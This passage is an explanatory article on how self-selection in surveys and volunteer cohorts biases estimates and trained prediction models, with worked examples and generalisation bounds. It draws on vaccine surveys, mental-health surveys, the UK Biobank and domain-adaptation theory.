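A larger sample does help when the data cover nearly everyone. Meng compares a 1% random survey with a 60% response rate to an administrative file that covers 80% of the population. The middle factor is about 26 times smaller for the file, so the file has the smaller error unless its correlation is more than 26 times as large. Meng would trust the file in this case, but he is no longer confident if it covers only half the population. Opt-in surveys rarely cover anywhere near half.

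### Three surveys of vaccine uptake

Bradley and colleagues, including Meng, applied the identity to the three vaccine surveys described in the first section, which was possible because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting first doses. All three surveys invited people at random, so their errors are evidence about self-selection and gaps in the lists they drew from, not about opt-in recruitment in the strict sense.

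| | Axios-Ipsos | Household Pulse | Delphi-Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical number of responses | 1,000 per wave | 75,000 per wave | 250,000 per week |
| Random invitations sent to | Members of a panel recruited by post | Households with a known mobile number or email | Active Facebook users |
| Weighting variables | Age, gender, race, education, region, metropolitan status, income and, in 6 of 11 waves, party | Age, sex, education, state, race and ethnicity, household size | Age, gender, state and some undisclosed traits |
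| Share with high school or less, before weighting (39% of adults) | 35% | 14% | 19% |
| The same, after weighting | 39% | 39% | 21% |
| Overstatement of uptake, mid-May 2021 | 4.2 points | 14 points | 17 points |

The small panel's 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a chart and were far from the CDC figure. In April 2021, its 250,000 weekly responses had an effective sample size below 10. Its error was about 16 points, which is typical of a random sample of 10. Late reports from the states could have made the CDC's count somewhat wrong, so Bradley and colleagues repeated the calculation with the count 5% higher and 5% lower. The Facebook error then ranged from 14 to 20 points and the Household Pulse error from 11 to 17.

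The Facebook survey's organisers didn't weight on education, which explains part of its error, since people without degrees were less likely to be vaccinated. This can't be the main explanation, because the Census Bureau weighted the Household Pulse on education and race, and its estimate was still 14 points too high. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one March wave of the Axios-Ipsos panel using only age and gender, much as the Facebook team had done. The panel's overestimate rose from 1 point to 2, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high at that time. Most of the difference therefore came from who was in the data before weighting.

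The panel may also have been accurate because self-selection began in a small group. When a survey has several stages, the population size that magnifies the error is the size of the group at the stage where self-selection begins. About half of the Axios-Ipsos invitees responded, so if the panel itself was representative, that group was only about 2,000 people. For the Household Pulse, it was about a million invited people, or all 255 million adults if households without contact details already differed from the rest. This explanation depends on the panel being representative, which is hard to accept fully because most people refuse to join such panels.

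One accurate panel doesn't show that small surveys are accurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the CDC figure too.

### The Facebook team's reply

In *Big data, big problems* (2021), Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani, who helped run the Facebook survey at Carnegie Mellon University, replied to a draft of the vaccine paper. They accept that their survey overstated uptake, but dispute what ρ measures and whether the average was the right thing to judge.

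Their best argument is that ρ can rise while everyone's willingness to answer stays the same. They imagine two groups of equal size. People in the first are four times as likely to respond as people in the second, and twice as likely to be vaccinated. The first group therefore supplies 80% of the respondents. Early in the campaign, with 20% of the first group and 10% of the second vaccinated, true uptake is 15% and the survey gives 18%. Later, with 80% and 40% vaccinated, true uptake is 60% and the survey gives 72%. The error has grown from 3 points to 12 and ρ has nearly tripled, although people are as likely to respond as before. Bradley and colleagues mention the same possibility. The growing errors of early 2021 are therefore not evidence that the surveys were reaching a narrower set of people each month.

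Reinhart and Tibshirani point out that an analyst who computes ρ by comparing answers with a benchmark includes every kind of error in it. If an intimidating interviewer frightened everyone in a random sample into claiming to be vaccinated, the computed ρ would be large even though the sample had no selection bias. Bradley and colleagues concede that in such cases their figure is a general index of error and not a true correlation. Question wording could be one source of such error. Axios-Ipsos asked whether people knew anyone who had received the vaccine, with "Yes, I have" among the options, while the other two surveys asked people directly about themselves. Unvaccinated people might find the Axios-Ipsos version easier to answer honestly, but nobody had tested the wordings side by side. The objection is even stronger for paid opt-in panels, where false answers are common.

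The survey's designers had built it to spot changes and compare places, so they also asked how large a random sample would need to be to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as their survey did. It would have needed over 70,000 people early in the campaign, nearly 4,000 on 27 March (one of the survey's worst dates), and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. These numbers are all far higher than 10, but still far below the 250,000 responses the survey collected each week, even though the survey was designed to compare places.

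### Levels, changes and differences between groups

*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) tested the Facebook survey on several quantities and repeated the original comparison in India. The survey's estimates of the level of vaccine uptake were less accurate in India than in the US. In India, the Facebook survey had about 25,000 respondents a week and a typical error of 39 percentage points, compared with 16 points for a telephone survey of about 2,700 people. The effective sample size was 2 for the Facebook survey and 9 for the telephone survey.

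The survey estimated changes in uptake over time much more accurately than the level of uptake, because subtracting one biased figure from another removes any error they share. In the US data, the effective sample size was about 10,000 for the change from one week to the next, compared with 15 for the level. It was about 2,000 for the gap between men and women, though the survey underestimated that gap.

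Measuring weekly changes instead of levels does not remove all of the error. Bradley and colleagues object that both big surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. The two-group example shows why: the survey estimate is always 1.2 times true uptake, so the estimated weekly rise is also 1.2 times the true rise. Yang and colleagues found a typical weekly error of 0.7 points. That is tolerable for detecting a sudden jump, but over the 14 weeks they studied, errors of that size in the same direction would add up to nearly 10 points. Anyone training a model on such data needs both levels and changes to be right, so evidence that the survey tracked weekly changes is only partly reassuring.

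The Indian results also show that ρ can be a very misleading measure of how selective a sample is. When only a tiny share of the population is in the data, ρ is small almost regardless of who answers, and the Indian survey covered a far smaller share than the US one. Yang and colleagues infer from the median correlations, 0.0040 in India and 0.0079 in the US, that selection was more biased in the US, but this doesn't follow when coverage differs so much. Even after weighting, 74% of the Indian respondents had been to college, compared with 13% of Indian adults. ρ can safely be compared between surveys only when they measure the same thing and cover similar shares of similar populations.

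### Using a correlation from the past

Nobody can estimate ρ from the sample alone, because it contains no one with S = 0 to compare the respondents with. The mathematical limits on ρ are too wide to help much. If a population splits evenly on a question and 1% of people answer, ρ can be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.1, which allows an error of 50 percentage points in either direction. A benchmark for a different question may not help either. Anyone who had checked the 2016 survey against Clinton's results alone would have found a correlation near zero and missed the error in Trump's.

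An analyst can borrow ρ from an earlier survey whose error is known. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, tried this on the 2024 edition of the same election study, which had 60,000 respondents. Its organisers draw a target list of adults from census data and pick the YouGov panel member who most resembles each one on traits such as gender and race. Trump's supporters were still underrepresented. The average correlation among confirmed voters was −0.0030, compared with −0.0045 in 2016. Chooi used the 2016 correlation to estimate the error for each state in 2024 and subtracted it from the unweighted estimates, which reduced the typical error in Trump's share from 13 points to 5.

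The correction used only information available before the election, but Chooi tested it afterwards, on one election, with the same candidate running as in 2016. He warns that the correlation could shift in future, particularly if the organisers change how they sample. He also reports effective sample sizes of 12 to 27 in every state, although the actual samples ranged from 85 people to 4,222. These figures all correspond to a single correlation of about 0.0044, so their similarity is built into the calculation and is not good evidence that sample size made no difference. The errors in the estimates are better evidence. In California and Texas, which had the biggest samples, the estimates of Trump's share were more than 10 standard errors from the result, while in Wyoming and Vermont they were within the usual margin. An error of a similar number of percentage points could be mistaken for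 chance in a sample of 88, but not in a sample of 4,000.

Chooi calculates that the survey, which had 2,503 respondents in Pennsylvania, would need about 130,000 there to be as accurate as a random sample of 1,000. This assumes that ρ would stay the same as the sample grew. But if the extra 127,500 people came from the same panel in the same proportions, ρ would rise and the effective sample size would hardly change.

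Researchers now also use ρ to test correction methods in simulations where the true answer is known. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) treats a large set of census records as the whole population, draws self-selected samples from it at several values of ρ, and compares how well different corrections recover the true answer. An analyst with a real opt-in sample and no benchmark can do something similar by assuming a range of values for ρ and calculating how far the estimate moves. If the sample contains 1% of the population and answers to the question are evenly split, each 0.001 of correlation moves the estimate by half a percentage point. The published margin of error and the standard generalisation bounds for trained models leave out this uncertainty, and both tighten as the sample grows.

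## How the sample's bias passes into a trained model

Meng's identity gives the error of one average for a whole population. A trained model in effect estimates a separate average for each type of person, so it can be right about some types and badly wrong about others. For people with traits x, it learns how common each outcome y is among those who responded. Bayes' rule relates that share to the true one:

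$$P(Y=y\mid X=x,S=1)=P(Y=y\mid X=x)\times\frac{P(S=1\mid X=x,Y=y)}{P(S=1\mid X=x)}$$

The fraction's numerator is the response rate among people with traits x and outcome y, and its denominator is the response rate among everyone with traits x. Among respondents with traits x, the share with outcome y matches the true share only when these two rates are equal. If nobody with traits x ever answers, the data contain nothing about them.

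### When answering depends only on traits the model receives

Suppose young people rarely answer a survey, but among people of the same age, supporters and opponents of a policy are equally likely to answer. This is selection on observed traits. The sample has too few young people, but their opinions are typical of their age group, so a model that receives age can learn the right probability of support for each age. Delord (2026) points out in *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability*, a paper on clinical prediction, that this holds however strong the selection is. A lopsided mix of ages is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a model's predictions are wrong.

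The model does have to be flexible enough to fit the true relation. Suppose the population has equal numbers of young, middle-aged and old adults, while the respondents are 10% young, 45% middle-aged and 45% old. Support for the policy doesn't rise steadily with age, so no straight line fits it exactly:

| Support for the policy | Young | Middle-aged | Old |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 30% | 30% | 60% |
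| Separate estimate for each age group, from a large sample | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Straight line fitted to the whole population | 25% | 40% | 55% |
| Straight line fitted to the respondents | 16% | 36% | 57% |

The straight line cannot fit every group exactly, and least squares leaves the largest error among the young respondents because they are few and add little to the total squared error. Compared with the line fitted to the whole population, the line fitted to the respondents is closer to the truth for the two larger groups and much further from it for the young.

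Flexible models need plenty of data on each group. In a sample of 1,000, the estimate for young adults would be based on 100 people and have a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, compared with just over 2 for the other groups. Modellers also tend to penalise complicated fits to keep a model from fitting noise. The penalty has most effect where data are scarce, so a flexible model may behave much like the straight line for the groups that seldom answer.

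Sahoo and colleagues found results consistent with this when they used the Household Pulse Survey to train models designed to withstand selection bias. Weighting the respondents to match the mix of traits in a telephone survey made their linear models slightly better at predicting that survey's answers but made little difference to their neural networks.

### When some types of people are missing altogether

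An online panel has no members who are offline. A model trained on the panel with internet use as an input therefore has no examples of people who don't use the internet, but it will still produce predictions for them. Those predictions depend on how the model is built, because the sample violates overlap, the condition that every type of person in the population has some chance of appearing in the sample.

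Suppose that 60% of respondents aged 30 support a policy, 50% of those aged 50 and 40% of those aged 70, and that nobody older responds. A straight line through these figures predicts 30% support among 90-year-olds. A decision tree, which sorts people into groups and predicts each group's average, would put 90-year-olds with the oldest respondents and predict 40%. Both models fit the survey figures perfectly, and more answers from people under 70 wouldn't show which is right about 90-year-olds. Choosing between them requires data on 90-year-olds or an assumption about them.

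Some combinations of traits can also be missing from a sample by chance. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* assumes that every combination of traits and outcomes in the population can also occur in the sample, but warns that this can fail in a finite dataset. Eight traits with five categories each make 390,625 combinations, about five times the number of responses in a typical Household Pulse wave. Models fill in missing combinations by treating similar people alike. This is fairly safe for a 45-year-old divorced graduate in Wyoming, who probably resembles divorced graduates of the same age elsewhere, but less safe for people who have never gone online, because whatever keeps them offline may also affect their answers.

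The gap is harder to notice when nobody records internet use. The model then gives offline 80-year-olds the same prediction as online 80-year-olds in the panel, and a check for empty categories doesn't reveal the problem.

### When people with the same traits answer at different rates

Take 1,000 people with the same age, education and other recorded traits, of whom 300 hold some view. Those who hold it answer a survey at a rate of 10%, and the others at 5%. That brings in 30 holders and 35 others, so the share among respondents is

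$$\frac{0.030}{0.030+0.035}=46\%$$

A perfectly trained model predicts 46% for everyone with these traits, although the true figure is 30%, and testing the model on held-out respondents appears to confirm the prediction.

This is selection on unobserved traits, and a simple rule describes its effect. The odds of a view are the share who hold it divided by the share who don't. Dividing the first equation for holders by the same equation for everyone else removes the bottom of the fraction and leaves

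$$\text{odds among respondents}=\text{odds in the population}\times\frac{\text{response rate of holders}}{\text{response rate of others}}$$

In the example, odds of 3 to 7 double to 6 to 7, or a share of 46%. Only the ratio of the response rates matters, so rates of 80% and 40% would also give 46%.

| True share | Holders 1.2 times as likely to answer | Twice as likely | Five times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
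| 1% | 1.2% | 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 12% | 18% | 36% |
| 30% | 34% | 46% | 68% |
| 50% | 55% | 67% | 83% |
| 90% | 92% | 95% | 98% |

An analyst who sees 46% can't calculate the true share without knowing the ratio of response rates. The true share is 30% if holders are twice as likely to answer as non-holders, 46% if they are equally likely, and 63% if they are half as likely, and the respondents' data look the same in all three cases.

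The harm depends on how people use the model. If the ratio is 2 for every type of person, the model overestimates everyone's probability but still ranks people correctly, which may be enough for a campaign that only wants to know whom to contact first. A model that predicts the more likely answer is wrong only for types whose true share is between a third and a half, because doubling their odds moves them past 50%. If someone averages the predictions to estimate public opinion, the errors don't cancel, because every prediction is too high.

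In *Risk Minimization Under Sampling Bias Arising from Customer Interactions*, Rome and Kreisel, who worked at the American internet provider Comcast, studied a case where a provider learns whether a customer's WiFi is slow only if the customer calls, and customers with slow WiFi are more likely to call. They proved that, among customers with the same traits, callers are then at least as likely to have slow WiFi as the group as a whole. They also trained models on about 20,000 simulated callers and tested them on the full simulated population, using log loss, a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes. When customers with slow WiFi were more likely to call at every level of risk, the loss was 0.79, compared with 0.66 for the best possible model. When this was true only for customers whose chance of slow WiFi was already above 60%, the loss was 0.66, the same as the best possible to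 two decimal places.

A model's average loss can improve when it moves from the sample to the population. Suppose an analyst scores the 46% prediction by squared error, the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The average is 0.249 among respondents but 0.236 in the whole population, because a 30–70 split is easier to predict than a nearly even one. The correct prediction of 30% would have scored 0.210 in the population. An analyst who compared only the first two numbers would probably conclude that the model had transferred well.

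### Recording the trait that drives response

Whether selection is on observed or unobserved traits depends partly on which traits the model is given. In the running example, suppose holders answer more often only because more of them are interested in politics. If 60% of holders and 20% of others are interested, and interested people answer at 15% and the rest at 2.5%, the response rates are still 10% for holders and 5% for others. Holders and others with the same level of interest answer equally often. If the survey records interest and the model is given it, the model therefore learns that 56% of interested people and 18% of uninterested people hold the view, and both figures are right for the population.

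To use this model on people who never took the survey, the analyst needs to know which of them are interested, and the census doesn't record that. Filling in the missing values at the respondents' rate brings the average prediction back to 46%, because 74% of respondents with these traits are interested, compared with 32% of the population.

Delord proves a general version of this result for medical records. Kidney specialists, for instance, can predict kidney failure from age, sex and a routine blood test, or add a urine test that doctors often order only when something worries them. A model that uses the urine test is trained on patients who seemed to need it. If an analyst then uses the tested patients' results to impute the missing ones for everyone else, this restores all the error that the extra predictor should have removed. Adding a predictor helps only if it captures the reason for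 selection and the analyst can measure it in the population.

### Associations that selection creates or hides

If people with Y are twice as likely to answer the survey as people without it, whatever their other traits, the odds of Y in the sample are double those in the population for every group, and the odds ratios between groups don't change. If people with Y are more likely to answer by a ratio that varies with X, the sample can show an association between X and Y that doesn't exist in the population.

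Suppose half of all adults follow politics, and the share is the same among busy people and people with spare time. Everyone answers a political survey at a rate of 10%, except busy people who don't follow politics, who answer at 2%. Half of the respondents with spare time will then follow politics, but 83% of the busy respondents will, because busy people who follow politics are five times as likely to respond as busy people who don't. A model trained on these answers would wrongly predict that busy people are much more likely to follow politics than people with spare time.

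The same response rates can hide a real difference. Suppose only one in six busy people follows politics, compared with half of people with spare time. Of 6,000 busy people, 1,000 follow politics and 5,000 don't, and 100 from each group answer the survey. Half of the busy respondents then follow politics, the same share as among respondents with spare time, so the sample shows no gap even though the true gap is 33 percentage points.

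Epidemiologists call this collider bias because two causes (here, spare time and interest) share one effect (being in the data). In a genetic example from *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes*, a study of data from volunteers, a person's sex appears to be partly heritable through chromosomes other than X and Y. The pattern shows up in the UK Biobank, a health study of over 500,000 volunteers, and among customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe, but not in datasets that people join more passively. No known biological mechanism could produce it. The likely explanation is that some genes affect men's and women's willingness to take part differently.

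### Anxiety and depression in two government surveys

The Household Pulse also asked about mental health. Vahratian, Blumberg and colleagues (2021), in *Symptoms of Anxiety or Depressive Disorder and Use of Mental Health Care*, reported that the share of adults with symptoms of an anxiety or depressive disorder rose from 36.4% in August 2020 to 41.5% in February 2021. The Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), the government's telephone survey, showed hardly any change. Kessler, Ruhm and colleagues (2022), in *Estimated Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Clinically Significant Anxiety and Depression*, used it to estimate that 12.4% of adults were affected between March and December 2020, compared with 12.1% in the same months of 2017 to 2019.

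These percentages aren't directly comparable. The Household Pulse figure is the share of people with symptoms of either condition over the past seven days. The BRFSS telephone survey asked people on how many of the past 30 days their mental health had not been good, and Kessler's team counted anyone who said 15 or more. They chose that cut-off to match a score of at least 6 on the PHQ-4, a standard four-question scale used in the Household Pulse. In 2018, 8,724 BRFSS respondents had also answered the PHQ-4.

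Large discrepancies remain even when surveys use the same scale. Several research groups compared PHQ-4 scores from the Household Pulse with scores from government surveys before the pandemic, and concluded that clinically significant problems had become three to five times as common. An earlier review by Kessler, Chiu and colleagues (2021), *Changes in Prevalence of Mental Illness Among US Adults*, estimated that they had actually become 1.3 to 1.5 times as common, based on studies that used the same methods before and during the pandemic. The Household Pulse's response rate was below 3% in its first phase and reached only about 10% later. The review's explanation is that people who respond to such online surveys differ psychologically from others of the same age and background. If so, this is selection on unobserved traits, which demographic weights don't correct.

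One piece of evidence for this predates the pandemic. In February 2019, a RAND online panel implied that about 8.0% of adults had a serious mental illness, compared with 3.4% in a government survey that interviewed people face to face in 2018. For selection alone to explain the gap, people with such an illness would have to be about 2.5 times as likely as others to be in the panel's data. But Kessler and colleagues had to derive the 8.0% from answers to a question about people's worst month of the past year. People may also admit more on a screen than to an interviewer, which would be a difference in measurement rather than in who took part. Kessler and colleagues acknowledge that non-response could have substantially biased the telephone survey too.

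All of these are comparisons of survey estimates. Sahoo and colleagues credit Kessler's group with showing that a prediction model trained on the Household Pulse overestimates mental illness compared with one trained on the telephone survey, but the 2022 paper fitted models only to the telephone data. A biased sample can still bias a model, because a standard logistic or Poisson regression, fitted with an intercept and no penalty, makes predictions whose average equals the average outcome in its training data. If too many respondents are depressed, the model's predictions of depression for people like the respondents are too high on average.

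Sahoo and colleagues measured prediction error by testing their Household Pulse models on the telephone respondents. The models predicted a person's PHQ-4 score from 44 facts about the person and their state. Models trained to allow for unobserved selection had a lower loss on the telephone respondents than models trained in the standard way, but a higher loss on held-out Household Pulse respondents. Standard linear models, neural networks and ensembles of decision trees performed about equally well, which suggests that the error didn't come mainly from the models being too simple. The 2021 telephone survey didn't include the PHQ-4, so Sahoo and colleagues estimated each person's score from the question about days of poor mental health, which may have added to the measured error.

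### Volunteer health cohorts as training data

Medical researchers train many models on data from volunteers whose health they follow for years. The UK Biobank invited nine million people and 5.5% took part, according to *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*. The participants were healthier, had healthier habits and were better educated than the general population. When researchers weighted them to resemble a representative sample of the people the Biobank had aimed to recruit, they found that nearly all the original associations between pairs of demographic traits were biased, and some changed direction after weighting. *Increasing Representativeness in the All of Us Cohort Using Inverse Probability Weighting* raises the same concern about All of Us, an American research programme whose participants also volunteer.

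The Biobank result is evidence of bias in estimates, which doesn't translate directly into prediction error. The weights could correct only for traits the researchers had measured. A flexible model given all those traits would have avoided that part of the bias, because the selection behind it depended on traits the model could observe. A model given only one or two of them could have learned a relation in the wrong direction.

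In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained Delphi-2M, a model built like a small language model, on the medical histories of 402,799 Biobank participants to predict the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. They then tested it, without retraining, on 1.93 million people in Denmark's national disease registry. The average AUC was 0.67 in Denmark and 0.69 in the Biobank. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to someone who develops the disease than to someone who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

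The small drop means the model still ranks patients by risk nearly as well, but AUC doesn't measure whether the predicted level of risk is right. A model that halved everybody's odds of a disease would have the same AUC as one that got them right. Shmatko and colleagues found that predicted rates closely matched observed rates within five-year age bands, but they checked this on Biobank participants held out from training, who had also volunteered. The Danish test doesn't isolate the effect of volunteering, because the country and its medical records differ too.

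A model trained on the Biobank will underestimate the risk of dying young. The Biobank enrolled people in middle age or later, so anyone who died at 30 had no chance of being in the data. By the odds rule, the risk of dying at 30 that a model estimates from this cohort is zero.

Larger drops in AUC have occurred between hospitals. The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns doctors that a patient may be developing sepsis, had an AUC of 0.73 according to the company that sells it, but Sahoo and colleagues cite an independent test at Michigan Medicine that found 0.63. The company had trained the model on data from three healthcare systems, and hundreds of hospitals used it. A follow-up study suggested that patients' other illnesses and the way sepsis showed itself varied between hospitals. The case shows that an unrepresentative training set can make predictions worse, but it doesn't show how much self-selection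 does so, because the company chose the hospitals and the patients hadn't volunteered.

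## What generalisation theory guarantees and what it leaves out

Generalisation theory relates a model's loss on the data an analyst has to its loss on data the analyst hasn't seen. Its standard results explain why a large held-out test is convincing. They assume that new people come from the same distribution as the people in the data, which is false when an analyst trains on self-selected respondents and applies the model to everyone. Some later results allow the two distributions to differ, but each contains a term or an assumption that nobody can check from the sample.

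### Measured loss and the risk under P

Take a model h that an analyst fixed before looking at the test data. Suppose its loss on each person lies between 0 and 1, as it does when a wrong guess scores 1 and a right one 0. Its measured loss, L̂(h), is its average loss on n respondents drawn independently from P. Hoeffding's inequality, which Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, applies to this case, limits how far the measured loss is likely to be from the risk under P. With probability at least 1 − δ,

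$$\big|\hat L(h)-R_P(h)\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With 250,000 respondents, about as many as the Facebook survey had each week, the right side is √(3.69/500,000), or 0.27 percentage points. If the model gets 20% of them wrong, the analyst can be 95% confident that its error rate under P is between 19.7% and 20.3%. With 1,000 respondents, the margin is 4.3 points. The inequality holds for every P and every model, so the analyst doesn't need to know anything about either.

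The guarantee doesn't hold for a model that the analyst picked because it did well on the same data. Seldin imagines predicting whether a student's birthday falls on an even or an odd date from their ID number alone. There are 2n students, and the analyst sees the birthdays of n of them. If the candidate models include every possible table of IDs and answers, one of them will fit the observed students perfectly. Its predictions for the others, who make up at least half of the total, are no better than chance, so its true error rate is at least 25%.

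The usual solution is to make the guarantee cover every candidate at once. If each of M models has a small chance of looking much better or worse than it is, the chance that at least one does is at most M times as large. The 2/δ in the formula then becomes 2M/δ. Since M is inside a logarithm, choosing among a million models widens the margin for 250,000 respondents only from 0.27 to 0.59 points.

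A model with adjustable coefficients has infinitely many versions, so M is infinite and this simple count fails. Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) analysis instead counts the different ways the models could label a finite sample. In PAC-Bayesian analysis, the analyst states a preference among models in advance and measures how far the data have shifted it. These margins also shrink as the sample grows, unless the set of candidate models is too rich for the amount of data.

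Seldin lists two assumptions behind all of these results: the data are independent draws from one distribution, and the new cases come from that same distribution. Independence can fail when panel members answer repeated waves of a survey, and 250,000 responses then contain less information than responses from 250,000 separate people. Seldin's example of the second assumption failing is a language model trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and used on Twitter. With a self-selected sample, Hoeffding's inequality still holds for the risk under P, but an analyst would be wrong to apply it to the risk under Q.

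### The selection gap and the sampling gap

Adding and subtracting the risk under P splits the error of a held-out test into two parts:

$$R_Q(h)-\hat L(h)=\underbrace{\big[R_Q(h)-R_P(h)\big]}_{\text{selection gap}}+\underbrace{\big[R_P(h)-\hat L(h)\big]}_{\text{sampling gap}}$$

The selection gap is the difference between the model's risk in the population and its risk among people like the respondents. The sampling gap exists because the analyst has data from only some of the people who might have responded. Hoeffding's inequality bounds only the sampling gap.

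The crude model from the first section predicted that everyone was vaccinated, which was wrong for 40% of respondents and 50% of the population. If a survey keeps recruiting in the same way, its gaps are:

| Respondents | Sampling gap at 95% confidence, at most | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 10 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 10 points |
| 250,000 | 0.27 points | 10 points |
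| 1,000,000 | 0.14 points | 10 points |

Meng's identity gives the size of the selection gap if each person's answer is replaced with the model's loss on that person. The gap depends on the correlation between being in the data and being hard to predict. It is zero if non-respondents are, on average, as easy to predict as respondents. Doubling everyone's chance of responding leaves the gap unchanged, as it does for survey averages, because the correlation rises enough to offset the higher response rate.

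The standard safeguards in machine learning deal with the sampling gap. In cross-validation, the analyst divides the respondents into, say, ten groups, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each group has been used for testing. Early stopping ends training once the loss on held-out respondents stops falling. Regularisation is the penalty on complicated models mentioned in the last section, and analysts often set its size by cross-validation. These methods can all change the selection gap, because it depends on the model, but the analyst cannot tell whether it has grown or shrunk.

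They can also lead the analyst to choose the worse model. In the last section's example, 30% of people with the same traits held a view, but 46% of the respondents did, because holders were twice as likely to answer. Suppose the analyst uses cross-validation to choose between a model that predicts 46% for these people and one that predicts 30%. Among respondents, the average squared error is 0.249 for the 46% prediction and 0.275 for the 30% prediction, so the analyst picks 46%. In the population, as that section showed, the 30% prediction has the lower error. With a larger survey, the analyst would be more likely to make the wrong choice.

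### Different populations, same sample

In the running example, 65 of 1,000 people replied, including 30 who hold the view. A second population with the same traits, in which 46% hold the view and everyone replies at a rate of 6.5%, would also produce 65 replies, including 30 from holders. An analyst could not tell which population the answers came from, however many times they repeated the survey.

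Statisticians say that the population share is not identified, meaning that different values of it are compatible with the same distribution of data. A better algorithm can't solve this problem, because it would receive the same data from both populations and make the same prediction for both, although the right answer is 30% in one and 46% in the other.

The economist Charles Manski worked out in 1989 what such data can establish without any assumption about the people who didn't answer. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply his argument to polls. The population share is a weighted average of the share among respondents and the share among everyone else:

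$$P(Y=1)=P(Y=1\mid S=1)\,P(S=1)+P(Y=1\mid S=0)\,P(S=0)$$

A survey with random invitations reveals every term on the right side except the share of non-respondents who hold the view, which could be anything from 0 to 1. In the running example, respondents who hold the view make up 3% of the population and non-respondents make up 93.5%. The population share is therefore between 3%, if no non-respondent holds the view, and 96.5%, if they all do. The width of Manski's bounds equals the share of people who didn't respond, so collecting more answers at the same response rate doesn't narrow them.

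Dominitz and Manski use a *New York Times* and Siena College poll from the summer of 2024 as an example. The pollsters tried to reach more than 113,000 registered voters, and 1,532 responded, or about 1.36%. Among those who chose between Donald Trump and Joe Biden, 54.4% chose Trump. The published margin of sampling error was 2.8 points. Manski's bounds put Trump's share between 0.7% and 99.4%.

A pollster who knows nothing about non-respondents, and wants the estimate with the smallest worst-case error, should report the midpoint of the bounds, which here is 50.1%. Dominitz and Manski also propose publishing a total margin of error, the square root of the largest possible mean squared error. For the midpoint it is

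$$\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{P(S=1)^2}{n}+P(S=0)^2}$$

This comes to 49 points for the *Times* poll. Only the first term under the root contains n, and it is already negligible.

Nobody believes that Trump's support could have been 0.7%, and polls seldom miss by close to 49 points. Even the Facebook vaccine survey missed by only 17 points. But a pollster who relies on this record is using information from outside the sample and assuming that the next survey will resemble earlier ones. Dominitz and Manski let the pollster use such knowledge to set limits on the non-respondents' preferences. If between 30% and 60% of non-respondents hold the view in the running example, the population share is between 31% and 59%. The range is still wide because nearly everyone is a non-respondent. A high response rate helps much more than a large sample. If 80% of people answered and 46% of them held the view, the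 population share would be between 37% and 57% with no assumptions.

The same arithmetic applies to a model's error rate, because whether the model is wrong about a person is also a yes/no fact. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of held-out respondents and the response rate is 6.5%. Without any assumption about non-respondents, its error rate in the population could be anywhere from 0.65% to 94%.

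### Bounds for two distributions

Training on one distribution for use on another is called domain adaptation in machine learning, and researchers have proved bounds for this situation too. The best known comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They assume that the analyst has complete records from a source, such as survey respondents, and records without the outcome from a target, such as census records that contain people's traits but not their opinions. Let P_X and Q_X be the distributions of the traits alone, and let H be the set of prediction rules the analyst is choosing from. Every rule h in H then satisfies

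$$R_Q(h)\le R_P(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(P_X,Q_X)+\lambda$$

- R_P(h) is the risk among people like the respondents, which the analyst can estimate from held-out data.
- The divergence term, ½d, compares how often two rules in H disagree with each other among the respondents and in the population. It is the largest difference in disagreement that any pair of rules produces. The analyst can estimate it without knowing anyone's outcome. A closely related measure comes from training a model to tell respondents' records from census records: the worse the model does, the more alike the two groups are.
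- λ is the smallest total error that any single rule in H can achieve on the two distributions, adding its risk under P to its risk under Q. Calculating it requires the outcomes of people who never answered.

The full theorem adds a margin for error in estimating the divergence from samples. This margin shrinks slowly as the samples grow. For linear rules on nine traits, with 250,000 records in each sample, it is about 13 percentage points at 95% confidence.

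The term λ is a poor measure of the damage from selection. In the vaccine example with no recorded traits, the only rules are "everyone is vaccinated" and "nobody is". The divergence is zero because there are no traits to differ. The better rule has a risk of 0.40 under P and 0.50 under Q, so λ is 0.90. The bound on the error rate is then 0.40 + 0.90, or 130%, which is true but useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. λ is large whenever an outcome is hard to predict, even if the sample is perfectly representative, and survey answers are often hard to predict from demographic traits.

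An earlier theorem in the same work is more useful for understanding surveys. It replaces λ with the average difference between f_P(x), the share of respondents with traits x who have the outcome, and f_Q(x), the same share in the population. It also uses a stricter divergence, which nobody can estimate reliably from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. In the vaccine example the shares are 60% and 50%, so the bound is 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50, which equals the true error rate. In the running example the difference is 16 points.

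Ben-David and colleagues expect this difference to be small in practice. That is reasonable for spam filtering, one of their main examples, because people who receive different emails mostly agree on what counts as spam. It's less reasonable for a self-selected survey, where selection on unobserved traits directly changes the share who have the outcome. The analyst can't measure that change without outcomes from non-respondents.

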